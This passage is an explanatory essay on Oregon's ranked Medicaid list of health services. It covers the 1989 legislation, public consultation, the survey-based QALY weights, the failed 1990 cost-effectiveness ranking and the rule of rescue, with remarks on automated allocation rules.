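# Turning Public Priorities into Allocation Rules: Oregon's Ranked List of Health Services and Its Lessons for Automated Systems

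## What did Oregon set out to do, and what does legitimacy mean here?

The Prioritized List of Health Services ranks medical treatments from most to least important. The US state of Oregon has used it since 1994 to decide what its Medicaid programme pays for. Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes, funded jointly by the federal government and the states, and each state runs its own version under federal rules. A commission appointed by the governor produced Oregon's ranking, and it first had to find out what Oregonians valued in health care. The legislature then decided how far down the list the budget would reach. Perry and Hotze (2011), in *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*, knew of no other state that had adopted such a list.

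Oregon's list is a long-running, well-documented attempt to turn the public's value judgments into a rule precise enough for clerks and computers to apply. Anyone who wants an AI system to allocate something according to public priorities must do much the same.

### Fewer people or fewer services

In the 1980s a person could be very poor and still not qualify for Medicaid. Federal law tied eligibility to categories such as pregnancy, old age, disability and having children, as well as to income, so a childless adult with no money usually got nothing. People inside the categories were covered for nearly every medical service. Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, reports that only 57 percent of Oregonians below the federal poverty level were eligible. Vachiere (1994), in the law review comment *Stalled on the Road to Health Care Reform*, puts the number of uninsured poor people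 excluded from the programme at about 120,000. A family of four with $541 a month had too much income to qualify, though private insurance would have cost them about $204 a month.

A legislature that wants to spend less on Medicaid can remove people from it, pay doctors and hospitals less, or cover fewer services. Bodenheimer notes that other states had removed thousands of families with little controversy. Oregon's decision to cut a service was very controversial.

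In July 1987 Oregon stopped paying for bone marrow, heart, liver and pancreas transplants. It kept paying for kidney and cornea transplants, which cost less and succeeded more often. Federal law classed transplants as optional, so the state could drop them without permission. The state welfare agency estimated that 34 transplants would have cost about $2.2 million that year, or some $65,000 each, and it moved the money into four programmes that served more people. One was to provide prenatal care for 1,500 women.

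Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia from the Portland area, made the decision famous. The Los Angeles Times reported his case in *A Transplant for Coby* (1987). In November 1987 a doctor told his mother that he qualified for a bone marrow transplant if she could find $100,000 in three weeks. Friends and neighbours raised $70,000 by 25 November, the date set for the operation. But a marrow sample from 19 November had shown leukaemia cells again, and the hospital could not proceed until chemotherapy had cleared them. He died on 2 December. Even with all the money, his mother said, "we couldn't have gone ahead with the transplant". Vachiere dates the death to 1988 and attributes it to the missing money, which oversimplifies what happened. State funding might have got him to the hospital a little sooner, while he was still in remission, but nobody can know whether it would have.

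John Kitzhaber, an emergency physician and president of the Oregon Senate, chaired the legislative board that debated the transplant cut in January 1988. The board voted not to restore the funding, which UPI (1988) reported would have paid for transplants for up to five people. Kitzhaber concluded that the state had no policy. In a passage that Vachiere quotes, he asked what would justify paying for transplants before more prenatal care, or for eight transplants rather than nine.

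Kitzhaber proposed to cover everyone below the poverty level and to limit which services were covered. A limit on services can exclude the treatments that do the least good, whereas someone who loses eligibility loses cheap and effective care too. In his emergency department, Kitzhaber had seen people who had lost Medicaid arrive with serious illnesses that a doctor could have treated earlier.

The argument against him was that people already on Medicaid would give up some services to make room for other poor people, while the better-off would give up nothing. The health analyst Emily Friedman, whom Bodenheimer quotes, wrote that the plan "denies care only to the politically powerless poor". The philosopher Daniel Callahan thought the choice between cutting people and cutting services was "at least a moral toss-up". That seems right only if the lost services are worth about as much as the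 coverage gained. The case for the plan therefore depended heavily on whether anyone could pick out the least valuable services.

### The 1989 law and its division of powers

The legislature passed three bills in 1989. Senate Bill 534 set up a subsidised insurance pool for people whom private insurers refused. Senate Bill 27 opened Medicaid to everyone with an income below the federal poverty level and tied its benefits to a ranked list. Senate Bill 935 required employers to insure their workers, with a minimum package that matched Medicaid's. On paper, this answered Friedman's objection, because the same list would apply to many working Oregonians.

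A new Health Services Commission of eleven people did the ranking: five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers. (The Health Evidence Review Commission, which the legislature created in 2011, now does this work.) The statute called for a list of services "ranked by priority from the most important to the least important", according to the comparative benefit of each to the whole population the programme would serve. Commissioners also had to seek public involvement through community meetings and build a consensus on the values that would guide the ranking.

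Once the Commission had its list, an independent actuarial firm estimated what each item would cost. The legislature then chose how much to fund, which set the funding line, the point on the list below which Medicaid normally does not pay. Legislators could move the line, but they could not reorder the list, change the actuaries' figures, or save money by paying doctors less. To drop one treatment, they had to drop everything ranked below it.

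Kitzhaber describes this as a firewall between the ranking, which would be "objective and evidence-based", and the budget, which is political by nature. But the ranking could not be as objective as he suggests. Evidence can show how often a treatment works and how long the benefit lasts, but not whether relieving many people's pain matters more than saving a few lives. The legislature evidently knew this, because it had the Commission hold meetings about values. Eleven unpaid appointees therefore made the hardest value judgments, and elected politicians could not overrule them item by item.

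Federal rules did not allow this plan. A state could drop optional services, as Oregon had done with transplants, but it had to provide the mandatory ones, and Oregon meant to rank both kinds together. It therefore needed a waiver, which is federal permission under section 1115 of the Social Security Act to depart from Medicaid rules. The waiver Oregon eventually got lifted the requirements on the amount, duration and scope of services and provided federal money for the newly eligible adults.

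The waiver also gave the federal government a say over the funding line. In 1997 the legislature tried to move the line from 581 to 574, which would have cut seven items, but federal officials let it move only to 578.

The law did not specify how the Commission should measure benefit. The Commission's first method was a formula that used what Perry and Hotze call an early form of the QALY.

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a score for health during that year, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. If a treatment raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, it yields (0.8 − 0.6) × 10 = 2 QALYs, the same as two extra years in full health. If the treatment costs $10,000, that is $5,000 per QALY, which an analyst can compare with the figure for any other treatment, whatever the disease.

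### A line of the list, and what software does with it

The list ranks condition-treatment pairs, each made up of a diagnosis and a treatment for it, and the same patient may fall under several. On the 1995 list, for example, medical therapy for hepatorenal syndrome, kidney failure that comes with severe liver disease, was at line 743 of 745. Comfort care, which the same patient could receive, was at line 260.

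Each pair is also a set of billing codes. Line 5 appears as follows in *Behavioral Health Services* (2022), an extract from the list by the Oregon Health Authority, the state agency that runs Medicaid. The two rows of procedure codes are shortened here.

| Field | Entry on line 5 |
|---|---|
| Condition | Tobacco dependence |
| Treatment | Medical therapy/behavioral counseling |
| Diagnosis codes (ICD-10) | F17.200–F17.228, F17.290–F17.299, Z71.6, Z72.0 |
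| Procedure codes (CPT) | 96156–96159, 99202–99215, 99406, 99407 and others |
| Further service codes (HCPCS) | S9453, D1320 and others |

American doctors record diagnoses with ICD-10 codes, from the International Classification of Diseases, and bill for their services with CPT and HCPCS codes. Suppose a doctor counsels a cigarette smoker on quitting and submits a claim with diagnosis F17.210 and procedure 99406. Both codes are on line 5 of the list. In 2026 Medicaid funds lines 1 to 470 out of 641, so it pays the claim. In general, a claim with diagnosis code *d* and procedure code *p* passes if both codes appear together on some line from 1 to the funding line *L*. When the legislature changes *L*, it changes what Medicaid covers for thousands of patients without anyone looking at their files.

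Here, automated allocation means using software to apply a rule to individual cases and decide who gets a limited good. The software does not have to learn anything or exercise judgment. A ranked list of coded pairs fits this definition because the inputs are codes, the test is a lookup and the output is a decision about one person's care. The Oregon Health Authority explains in its *Notice of Intent* (2026) that claims processing, service authorisation and denial notices in the state's Medicaid computer system all follow the structure of the list, down to stock phrases such as "paired above the line". The Commission had already weighed the illnesses against one another in its meetings.

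The lookup does not settle every case. Surgery for back pain is on line 343, which is funded, but Medicaid pays for it only if the patient meets detailed clinical criteria in a note to the list. Medicaid also pays for the visits and tests that establish a diagnosis, wherever that diagnosis ranks. Under the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List of Health Services* (2026), a patient may also get treatment for a condition below the line if that condition is making a funded one worse and treating it would help, and patients under 21 are entitled to whatever is medically necessary for them.

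In the 1990s the automatic part was even smaller. Bodenheimer found that the state enforced the list claim by claim only for the 13 percent of patients whose doctors billed it directly. The other 87 percent belonged to health plans that received a fixed monthly sum per member. The plans' medical directors could, and often did, approve treatments below the line.

### Two senses of legitimacy

A rule that refuses people medical care can be legitimate in two senses. Normative legitimacy is a body's right to make a decision, which depends on whether its authority, procedure and reasons are good enough that the people affected ought to accept the result, even if they dislike it. Sociological legitimacy is whether people actually accept the decision, which researchers can measure with surveys, complaints, lawsuits and votes.

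The transplant vote of January 1988 had some legitimacy because legislators had the authority to make the decision and made it openly, but the people it hurt did not accept it as legitimate. Supporters of the transplant programme, many with relatives in need of an operation, responded by announcing a petition to put the matter to the voters, and Coby Howard's aunt told UPI, "We will not give up."

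The planners of the Oregon Health Plan, as the reformed programme came to be known, wanted future refusals to rest on more than a vote. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *The Prioritized List* records principles that include publicly debated criteria reflecting a consensus of social values, and clear accountability for "the human consequences of funding decisions". These are normative standards. The planners may well have hoped that meeting them would also bring acceptance, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

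Three years after the list took effect, Bodenheimer reported that the plan was politically popular and that serious complaints about the list were hard to find. This is good evidence that Oregonians in general accepted the plan. It is much weaker evidence that the patients denied services under the list, who were few and poor, accepted it, and it does not settle whether the Commission had the right to decide for them. It also does not show that the public liked how the Commission made the list, because Bodenheimer attributes the lack of complaints to other things, including expanded coverage and a funding cutoff so low on the list that most services below it did little good.

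### Timeline

- 1989: The legislature passes Senate Bill 27 and creates the Commission.
- 1990: In May the public sees a first list of about 2,000 procedures, which the Commission soon abandons.
- 1991: The Commission delivers a new list of 709 pairs, and the legislature funds it down to line 587.
- 1992: On 3 August the federal government refuses the waiver, citing the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), which forbids discrimination on the basis of disability.
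- 1993: On 19 March the Clinton administration grants the waiver.
- 1994: On 1 February the list begins to decide coverage.
- 2006–07: The Oregon Health Services Commission revises its ranking method for the first time since 1994 and uses the new one in its 2007 report.
- 2022: Federal officials approve a new waiver on terms that end the list's exemption by 1 January 2027.
- 2027: From 1 January a service's rank can no longer decide whether Medicaid pays for it.

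## How did Oregon find out what its citizens valued?

The 1989 law required public hearings and community meetings, and the Commission chose to add a telephone survey. Neither the meetings nor the survey required anyone to rank particular treatments. Hans and Hall (1992), in *The Oregon Plan*, a review for Australian readers, thought that asking the public to rate lists of procedures made little sense, because most people don't know how well the procedures work. People can judge what relief from pain or a longer life is worth. Michael Garland, who co-founded the group that ran the meetings, drew the same lesson from twenty years of them. In testimony printed in the Citizens' Health Care Working Group's *Working Group Public Meeting* (2005), he said people talked intelligently about the outcomes they wanted but became confused about specific services.

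### Hearings and community meetings

About 1,500 people came to the twelve hearings, and hundreds of them testified. The statute listed the groups the Commission had to hear from, among them advocates for elderly and disabled people, low-income Oregonians, and many health professions, including chiropractors and naturopaths. The political scientist Jack Nagel (1992), in *Combining Deliberation and Fair Representation in Community Health Decisions*, points out that the Commission gave the hearings two perfunctory pages in a voluminous report. The Commission found the testimony of little use for measuring how well treatments work, but concluded from it that people wanted dental, preventive and mental health care and treatment for addiction.

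The meetings were the more ambitious part. Garland and his colleagues had urged Kitzhaber to include them as well as hearings, so that citizens would talk to one another and not only to officials. To run them, the Commission hired Oregon Health Decisions, a non-profit that had drawn 5,000 people to 300 meetings on health policy in 1983 and 1984. In early 1990 it held 47 meetings around the state, with a total attendance of 1,048. The smallest had three participants and the largest 120.

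Each meeting lasted at least two hours. The first half hour was a briefing with a slide show. Participants then split into groups of six to ten, each facilitated by a trained volunteer, and warmed up by discussing eight imaginary patients. Next, each group sorted nine sample categories of care into "essential", "very important" and "important". The categories included treatment for alcoholism or drug addiction and treatment of fatal conditions that doctors cannot cure. In the last half hour, the groups reported to the whole room.

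The organisers cared less about the sorting than about the reasons people gave for it. In a typical meeting, as Garland described it, a facilitator would ask why a group thought newborn intensive care extremely important, and note the values behind the answer. The notes from every table went up on what the organisers called a graffiti wall, where anyone could object that the group had meant something else. A central office collected the facilitators' reports from all 47 meetings, counted how often each value was mentioned, and reduced the results to thirteen values. The table lists them in Hans and Hall's order, with Garland's later grouping of them as health, economic or social values.

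| Rank | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevention | Health |
| 2 | Quality of life | Health |
| 3 | Cost-effectiveness | Economic |
| 4 | Ability to function normally | Health |
| 5 | Equity | Social |
| 6 | Effectiveness of treatment | Economic |
| 7 | Benefit to many as opposed to few | Social |
| 8 | Treatment of mental health problems and chemical dependency | Health |
| 9 | Personal choice in treatment decisions | Social |
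| 10 | Community compassion | Social |
| 11 | Impact on society | Social |
| 12 | Length of life | Health |
| 13 | Personal responsibility | Social |

How often people mention a value is a poor measure of how much they care about it. Length of life came twelfth, below personal choice of treatment. It's hard to believe that Oregonians cared less about staying alive than about choosing their treatment, and some groups may not have mentioned length of life because nobody disputed it. The exercise probably prompted some of the answers too. One of the nine sample categories was preventive care that definitely averts early death or a loss of quality of life, and prevention and quality of life came first and second. A count of mentions also doesn't show how much of one value people would give up for another. The table shows a commissioner that cost-effectiveness and equity both matter, but not how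 to weigh them when she has to choose between a cheap treatment for many people and an expensive one for a few.

Still, the meetings changed what the Commission considered. It had started from lists of diagnoses and procedures, and Garland recalled that two of the values, prevention and community compassion, had no place on them. The Commission turned to lists from an expert task force on preventive services to cover prevention. Participants used "compassion" to mean standing by people whom medicine could not cure.

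The people at the meetings were unrepresentative of Oregon's population. Two-thirds were college graduates, and another 22 percent had some college education. Nagel reports that 69.2 percent worked in health or mental health care. (Hans and Hall give 56 percent for the health care industry, probably because they leave out mental health workers.) About a third had incomes of $50,000 or more. Some 8 percent were below the federal poverty level, compared with 11 percent of the state's population, so poor people were only somewhat underrepresented. But only 9.4 percent had no insurance, and only 4.4 percent, about 46 people or roughly one per meeting, were on Medicaid.

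Nagel suspects that mental health and addiction workers came in large numbers because they wanted the plan to cover their services. If so, they largely succeeded. Theirs is the only field named among the thirteen values, and the Commission later recommended that the legislature give the field seats on the Commission and include its services in the next list.

DiPrete and Coffman (2007), two officials who had worked on the reform since 1989, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the hearings, meetings and survey showed how much each condition mattered to "those who would be covered by the benefit package". This claim is hard to reconcile with the attendance figures for the meetings. The best defence is that in 1990 the planners still expected the list to set a minimum for all Oregonians, including those with insurance through an employer, though the state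 eventually applied it only to public programmes for people on low incomes.

### The telephone survey

The Commission had also wanted numbers from the meetings and proposed handing out a questionnaire. Oregon Health Decisions persuaded it to keep the two hours for discussion. Nagel thinks this was lucky, given who attended. He also thinks the Commission had a political reason to want a survey. Health professionals held most of its seats, and figures straight from the public would protect it from the charge that doctors had imposed their own values.

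Interviewers from Oregon State University made about 4,500 calls to random telephone numbers in early 1990 and completed 1,001 interviews of 30 to 40 minutes each. More than a third of the numbers were out of service, about a quarter of the people who answered refused, and about a fifth gave up before the end. Most of them hung up before saying anything about themselves, so nobody knows how they differed from the people who completed the interview. The fullest account of the survey is *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* by Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (1992).

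The survey used an adapted version of the Quality of Well-Being scale, on which full health scores 1 and death scores 0. To score a patient, an analyst starts at 1 and subtracts a weight for each symptom or limitation. Robert Kaplan and his colleagues in California had worked out the original weights from face-to-face interviews with 866 San Diego residents in 1974 and 1975. Take someone with a cough and shortness of breath (0.257) who spends most of the day in bed or in a chair (0.077) and cannot work but can still wash and dress (0.061). On the California weights the score is

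1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605,

so a year in that condition counts for about three-fifths of a year in good health.

Oregon wanted weights from its own citizens. Interviewers described 23 symptoms and six limitations on daily life, and respondents rated each situation from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. They were asked to imagine that the problem was permanent and that they had no other. Each person first rated the best possible state of health, and that rating became the benchmark for the rest. If someone gave the best state 90 and trouble talking 72, that person's loss from trouble talking was (90 − 72) / 100 = 0.18. The weight for the symptom was the average loss over all respondents. Wearing glasses had a weight of 0.055, and trouble with alcohol or drugs had the highest weight of any symptom, 0.455.

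### Weights by subtraction

For limitations on daily life, interviewers described four problems together, then removed them one at a time. The problems were staying in a hospital or nursing home, being in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls, needing help to eat or use the toilet, and losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma. The second question left out the loss of consciousness, the third also left out the hospital or nursing home, and the last included only the bed or wheelchair. The Commission's analysts used the difference between consecutive answers as the weight of the problem removed.

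The table builds the bundle back up from the bottom, so each weight is the further loss when one more problem is added.

| Situation | Problem added | Oregon weight | California weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem | In bed, or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | 0.560 | 0.077 |
| Two problems | Needs help to eat or use the toilet | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Three problems | Has to stay in a hospital or nursing home | 0.049 | 0.090 |
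| Four problems | Loses consciousness | 0.114 | 0.407 |

Most of the other weights were similar to California's. For 15 of the 27 that the Office of Technology Assessment could compare, the two states' weights were within 20 percent of each other. Three were very different. Two of these, the weights for the bed or wheelchair and for loss of consciousness, are in the table. The third, for using a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control, was 0.373 in Oregon and 0.060 in California. It came from a second bundle of questions, in which it was again the last problem left.

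The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that the subtraction had distorted the results. The two wheelchair items were the only limitations that respondents compared with the best possible health. Every other limitation was added to existing problems, as was loss of consciousness, the only symptom that interviewers combined with other problems. Going from perfect health to needing a wheelchair is a large loss, whereas someone who is already bedridden, in a nursing home and unable to eat alone has little health left to lose, so a coma appears to make only a small difference.

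The totals for the first bundle fit this explanation. The four Oregon weights add up to 0.829 and the four California weights to 0.680, so the totals are much closer than the two states' separate weights for the wheelchair or for loss of consciousness. People in both states evidently thought the whole bundle was very bad, but the two methods distributed the weight differently among the four problems. If Oregon's interviewers had removed the problems in another order, the wheelchair might have received a much smaller weight.

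Subtraction may not fully explain the walker result. The California description of that item also covered people who limped, used a cane or had trouble with stairs, so it included much milder cases. Kaplan's respondents also rated limitations in combination with symptoms, and his team used a statistical model to separate the two.

Whatever the cause, some of the weights look odd when compared. Respondents' answers made using a walker (0.373) about as bad as having a severe burn over large areas of the body (0.372). Seizures, blackouts or coma (0.114) came out less than a third as bad as stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea (0.370). An analyst who added up these weights would have been measuring the effects of the questionnaire as well as public opinion.

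The weights that agreed are also puzzling. California's respondents were told to imagine having a problem for a single day, while Oregon's were told to imagine having it for life. Yet pain on urinating or having a bowel movement had a weight of 0.299 in Oregon and 0.292 in California, even though a lifetime of pain ought to be worse than a day of it. The Office thought that people in both states may have ignored the instruction and pictured the problem as they had experienced it.

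### Inconsistent answers and differing experience

About 38 percent of respondents contradicted themselves at least once. About one in eight rated some health problem above the best possible health, and about as many rated one below the worst. Eight people rated the best state below the worst. On the questions that bundled problems together, 27 percent said at some point that having more problems was better than having fewer, for instance that using a wheelchair was worse than using a wheelchair and also needing help to eat.

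The respondents may still have had real preferences. The interviewers never reminded them of their earlier scores, and some of the bundled questions probably contained more than a person can keep in mind on the telephone. But the survey was least reliable for the people the list would affect most. Half of the respondents at or below the poverty level gave inconsistent answers, compared with 37 percent of those with higher incomes. People on Medicaid and members of ethnic minorities were also more likely to answer inconsistently.

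The Commission kept every answer. It reported that dropping the inconsistent ones would not greatly change the weights, and it wanted to keep a sample that matched the state's population. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Commission should have corrected the weights first. When the Office tried a correction, 49 of the 709 condition-treatment pairs moved by ten lines or more, but none crossed the funding line at 587, which roughly supports the Commission's view, at least for coverage.

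The harder problem was that people who had lived with a condition often rated it differently from people who had only imagined it. In all twelve statistically significant differences, those with experience thought the condition less bad. For a walker or self-controlled wheelchair, the weight was 0.385 among the 922 people who had never used one and 0.238 among the 78 who had. Such differences are hard to see in the average for the whole sample, because people without experience of a serious condition nearly always outnumber those with it.

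It isn't clear which figure is right. People with experience of a condition know what it is like, but they may have lowered their expectations. Using wheelchair users' ratings lowers the value assigned to a treatment that keeps people out of wheelchairs, because those ratings imply there is less harm to prevent. When the Office substituted the weights of people with experience, 45 pairs moved by ten lines or more, and six crossed the funding line, three in each direction.

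Men and women also rated symptoms differently, including those of a condition that only women have. For painful periods, doctors estimated that an untreated patient had a 90 percent chance of discharge and pain and a 10 percent chance of sexual difficulties. Treatment lowered those chances to 20 and 5 percent and gave a 75 percent chance of full recovery. With women's weights, treatment raises the expected score from 0.698 to 0.926, a gain of 0.228. With men's weights, the gain is 0.261, because men rated both problems as worse than women did. Using women's weights moved the treatment ten lines down the list.

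The Office concluded that nobody should yet use weights like these to set priorities. The Commission did use them in its first formula and, to a much smaller extent, in the 1991 list. On disability grounds, federal lawyers later made the Commission remove the survey data, but it kept the results of the community meetings.

### Nagel's criticism and his remedy

Nagel complained that Oregon had separated informed discussion from representation, when a fair consultation needs both together. People at the meetings had time to learn about the problem and argue over it, but they did not represent the state. The telephone sample came much closer to representing the state, but its members had to score 31 complicated situations one after another with no preparation. Some situations were barely imaginable, such as a bad burn over large areas of the body that limits no activity. Calling the sample "representative"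 may be a little generous, given how many people refused or hung up, but the contrast with the meetings still holds.

He thought the problem with the meetings was predictable. The more time and effort a process takes, the fewer people volunteer for it, and those who do are unusual. Some come because their education makes it easier to take part, others because they have a stake in the decision, an employer encourages them, or they feel strongly about a cause. Publicity alone is unlikely to fix this, since it doesn't reduce the time and effort of attending.

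Opponents in Washington also used this weakness against the plan, and Sara Rosenbaum of the Children's Defense Fund asked, "how many poor children were at those meetings?"

Richard Grant, the president of Oregon Health Decisions, told Congress that the shortage of low-income participants was "perhaps our chief concern". But he said the meetings with more poor people had shown "no striking differences in values discussed". Nagel was not convinced. Medicaid recipients made up at most 14.3 percent of participants in any county, and research suggests that lower-status people have less influence in small groups of mixed status. Medicaid patients seated with nurses and administrators may not have said what they thought.

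The survey gives Grant some support. After the Office of Technology Assessment adjusted for age, experience of the condition and other characteristics, neither poverty nor being on Medicaid made a difference to the weights. This is better evidence than anything from the meetings because respondents answered alone and could not be intimidated by other participants, though the many inconsistent answers from poor respondents could have obscured a real difference.

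Even if rich and poor shared the same values, they might have disagreed about the plan. Two people who both put prevention first can still disagree about whether Medicaid patients should give up some treatments so that their uninsured neighbours can be covered. Nagel points out that apparently nobody had asked the poor themselves. The ethicist Leonard Fleck had told Congress that the strongest moral argument for the plan would be that poor people had freely chosen it over the existing system.

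Nagel's remedy was to select participants and pay them. He proposed separate focus groups for Medicaid recipients and the uninsured, usually of eight to twelve people. Participants would receive up to $75 a session and help with travel and babysitting. The organisers could first ask the groups whether they had concerns that others had missed, then ask them the same questions as the general public, and finally show them the finished list and ask whether they would accept it.

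Nagel wanted a random sample of citizens to represent the population as a whole. They would meet, be properly briefed and discuss the issues before answering the questionnaire. He borrowed the idea from two political theorists. Robert Dahl had imagined a panel of about 1,000 citizens who would study a single issue for up to a year, and James Fishkin had imagined about 600 meeting over a long weekend. Nagel thought that half a day, or a full day at most, would be enough for Oregon, and that the cost might be about the same as that of 47 meetings and a statewide poll.

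This would have dealt with several of the survey's faults, because people with a printed questionnaire and an afternoon to fill it in can compare their answers and correct them. It would not have settled whether wheelchair users' ratings should count for more than other people's, or fixed a method of subtraction that gave most of the blame to one item. Payment makes taking part easier, but some of the people invited would still have refused.

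The Commission consulted on a much smaller scale when it revised its ranking method in 2006. The Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* describes a survey sent to more than 200 "stakeholders", including randomly selected physicians, specialty societies, hospitals and clinics. Thirty-one replied, and thirty of them supported the new emphasis on prevention and chronic disease. The Commission then held five focus groups, whose members included the presidents of specialty societies, family doctors and representatives of service providers.

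## Why did the first formula fail, and what replaced it?

The Commission made its first list public on 2 May 1990. A computer had sorted the services by cost-effectiveness. Education Week reported 1,600 services on the list in *Child Advocates Take Aim at Ore. Health-Care Plan* (1990), while Perry and Hotze reported about 2,000. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the order conflicted with the judgment of every commissioner, physician or not. The Commission never sent the list to the legislature, and by February 1991 it had made another using a different method.

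### The formula

The Commission needed three numbers for each service: its cost, the number of years the benefit lasts, and the improvement in the patient's expected well-being. For the last of these, 54 panels of health care providers estimated how likely a patient was to end up in each state of health, with treatment and without it, and analysts applied the survey weights, as in the example of painful periods. The computer then worked out

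cost per QALY = cost of treatment ÷ (gain in expected well-being × years of benefit)

and put the services with the cheapest QALYs at the top.

This is the standard method in health economics. Milton Weinstein and William Stason wrote its best-known statement, which the physician David Hadorn quotes in *Oregon Priority-Setting Process*: the method "ensures that the maximum possible expected health benefit is realized" within a given budget. A programme that buys the cheapest QALYs first and stops when the money runs out gets as many QALYs as that money can buy.

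Hadorn became the first list's best-known critic with a 1991 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*. He pointed out, among other examples, that the list placed a dental cap for a tooth with an exposed or nearly exposed nerve next to surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and the woman can bleed to death.

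| | Dental cap | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $38 | $4,015 |
| Gain in expected well-being | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Years of benefit | 4 | 48 |
| QALYs gained | 0.32 | 34.08 |
| Cost per QALY | $119 | $118 |

Surgery for appendicitis was in the same part of the list, as Baron and Ubel (2001) note in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*. (They give the list 709 pairs, which is the length of its 1991 successor.)

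On these figures, the operation does more than a hundred times as much good as a tooth cap and costs more than a hundred times as much. The formula therefore implies that $4,015 does about the same amount of good whether it pays for one operation or for 105 caps, not that a capped tooth matters as much as a woman's life. Hans and Hall, in *The Oregon Plan*, thought this might explain why the list didn't look sensible to doctors and patients. A high position meant more health per dollar, but people read it as a claim about which treatments save more lives.

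They had good reason to read it that way, since the statute called for a ranking by importance. The formula instead ranked services by value for money. Even someone who understands the arithmetic may refuse to accept that 105 dental caps are worth one operation that saves a woman from bleeding to death.

Ranking the two treatments next to each other would have done no harm if the legislature had funded both. But a legislature short of money could have set the funding cutoff above both while still paying for cheap treatments of minor complaints higher on the list. DiPrete and Coffman recall that the formula ranked very cheap, very effective treatments for unimportant conditions, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, above moderately effective and moderately expensive treatments for very serious ones.

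### Were the numbers wrong?

The physician David Eddy argued in the same journal in 1991 that Oregon had not given cost-effectiveness analysis a fair trial. According to a letter in reply, *Cost Containment in Oregon*, he blamed errors in the cost data, vague definitions of the states of health, the omission of some things people value, and misuse of the method itself.

The data had many problems. Budetti (1991), in *Medicaid Rationing in Oregon*, pointed out that the Commission used providers' past charges to Medicaid, which are a poor guide to what a service costs to provide. He also doubted that anyone could know the effects of 1,600 services equally well, since researchers have studied some treatments closely and others hardly at all. The Commission had found the same unevenness when it reviewed the published studies, and for most treatments it relied on the clinical experience of the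 specialists it consulted. Budetti called the result "indefensible pseudo-science". That is harsh, because a doctor's informed guess is still evidence, but dividing one guess by the product of two others makes the answer look more exact than it is.

Errors of this kind distort the ranking of minor conditions most, and can move their treatments a long way up or down the list. If the panels overestimated the gain from both treatments in Hadorn's example by 0.04, the corrected gain for the life-saving operation would be 0.67, and its cost per QALY would rise by 6 percent, to $125. The gain for the cap would fall by half, to 0.04, and its cost per QALY would double, to about $238.

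The Quality of Well-Being scale made such errors likely. In the California version that Oregon adapted, a single item covers pain in the ear, tooth or jaw, crooked or missing teeth, a stuffy nose and any trouble hearing. A panel could not use this item to distinguish a bad toothache from a cold. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* gives the item's weight as 0.170. At that weight, six people who each have a stuffy nose for a year together lose slightly more than one year of healthy life.

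Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the 1990 list with estimates from published economic studies. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The list's correlation was 0.99 with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness figures but −0.08 with the published estimates. The computer had therefore applied the formula correctly, but the result was unrelated to what economists had found elsewhere. Published estimates also contain errors and come from studies with different methods, so a correlation near 1 would be unlikely. But a correlation near zero is hard to explain unless Oregon's data were very poor.

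This is strong support for Eddy on the data. It doesn't show that better data would have produced a list people could accept.

### The rule of rescue

Hadorn thought they would not. He blamed the *rule of rescue*, a term the ethicist Albert Jonsen had coined in 1986 after watching committees assess new medical technology. Committee members were willing to weigh costs against benefits for treatments that improved life, but not for treatments that saved it. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (Charlton, 2021) quotes Jonsen's remark that "We throw a rope to the drowning", which he applied to medicine by likening artificial hearts and transplant teams to the rope. Jonsen found the impulse morally important but feared it was becoming "more instinctive than rational".

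Hadorn saw the rule as a fact about human psychology: people cannot stand by while an identified person's life is visibly in danger and an effective rescue is available. Ectopic pregnancy and appendicitis fit this description because both can kill quickly and surgery usually works. A formula that adds up QALYs gives no extra weight to rescue, so it will sometimes rank these operations lower than people can tolerate.

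One objection is that the patients affected by a list are anonymous, whether they will need an appendectomy next year or a dental cap. März, Holm and Schlander (2021) review this debate in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*. Some critics they cite, including Richard Cookson and his colleagues, argue that an impulse to save the person in front of us has no place in policy, which deals only with statistical patients. The philosopher Weyma Lübbe replies that the policy determines in advance what a doctor at the bedside can do. Oregon had already learned this from the case of Coby Howard, who was not yet an identified patient when the state stopped paying for transplants.

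Scholars disagree about whether decision-makers should follow the rule. Nancy Jecker objects that it is an impulse without an ethical principle behind it, and that it draws money to hopeless cases at other patients' expense. John McKie and Jeff Richardson answer that people benefit from believing they live in a humane society, and that attempts to save life reinforce this belief. That benefit is real but hard to measure, and a commissioner who accepts it still has to decide how many dental caps to give up for it. Emily Largent and Steven Pearson take a middle position that seems sensible. They argue that a rescue may justify some extra spending, but that decision-makers still have to consider what the money would have done for others.

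The rule of rescue also explains only part of what bothered the commissioners. DiPrete and Coffman's complaint covered serious conditions in general, including those that weren't immediately life-threatening. They concluded that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. Strictly speaking, the formula did measure importance, as the well-being a patient stood to lose, using weights from the public. The commissioners' reaction suggests that those weights were a bad measure of it.

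### Why ratings did not predict choices

The physician Peter Ubel tested this with Loewenstein and two other colleagues in *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996). They first asked economics students to value three states of health. Some students used a rating scale like Oregon's. Others said what gamble they would accept to avoid the condition (the standard gamble), or how much of their life they would give up to be rid of it (the time trade-off). In a second survey, the students chose between groups of patients, including people with appendicitis who would die without treatment.

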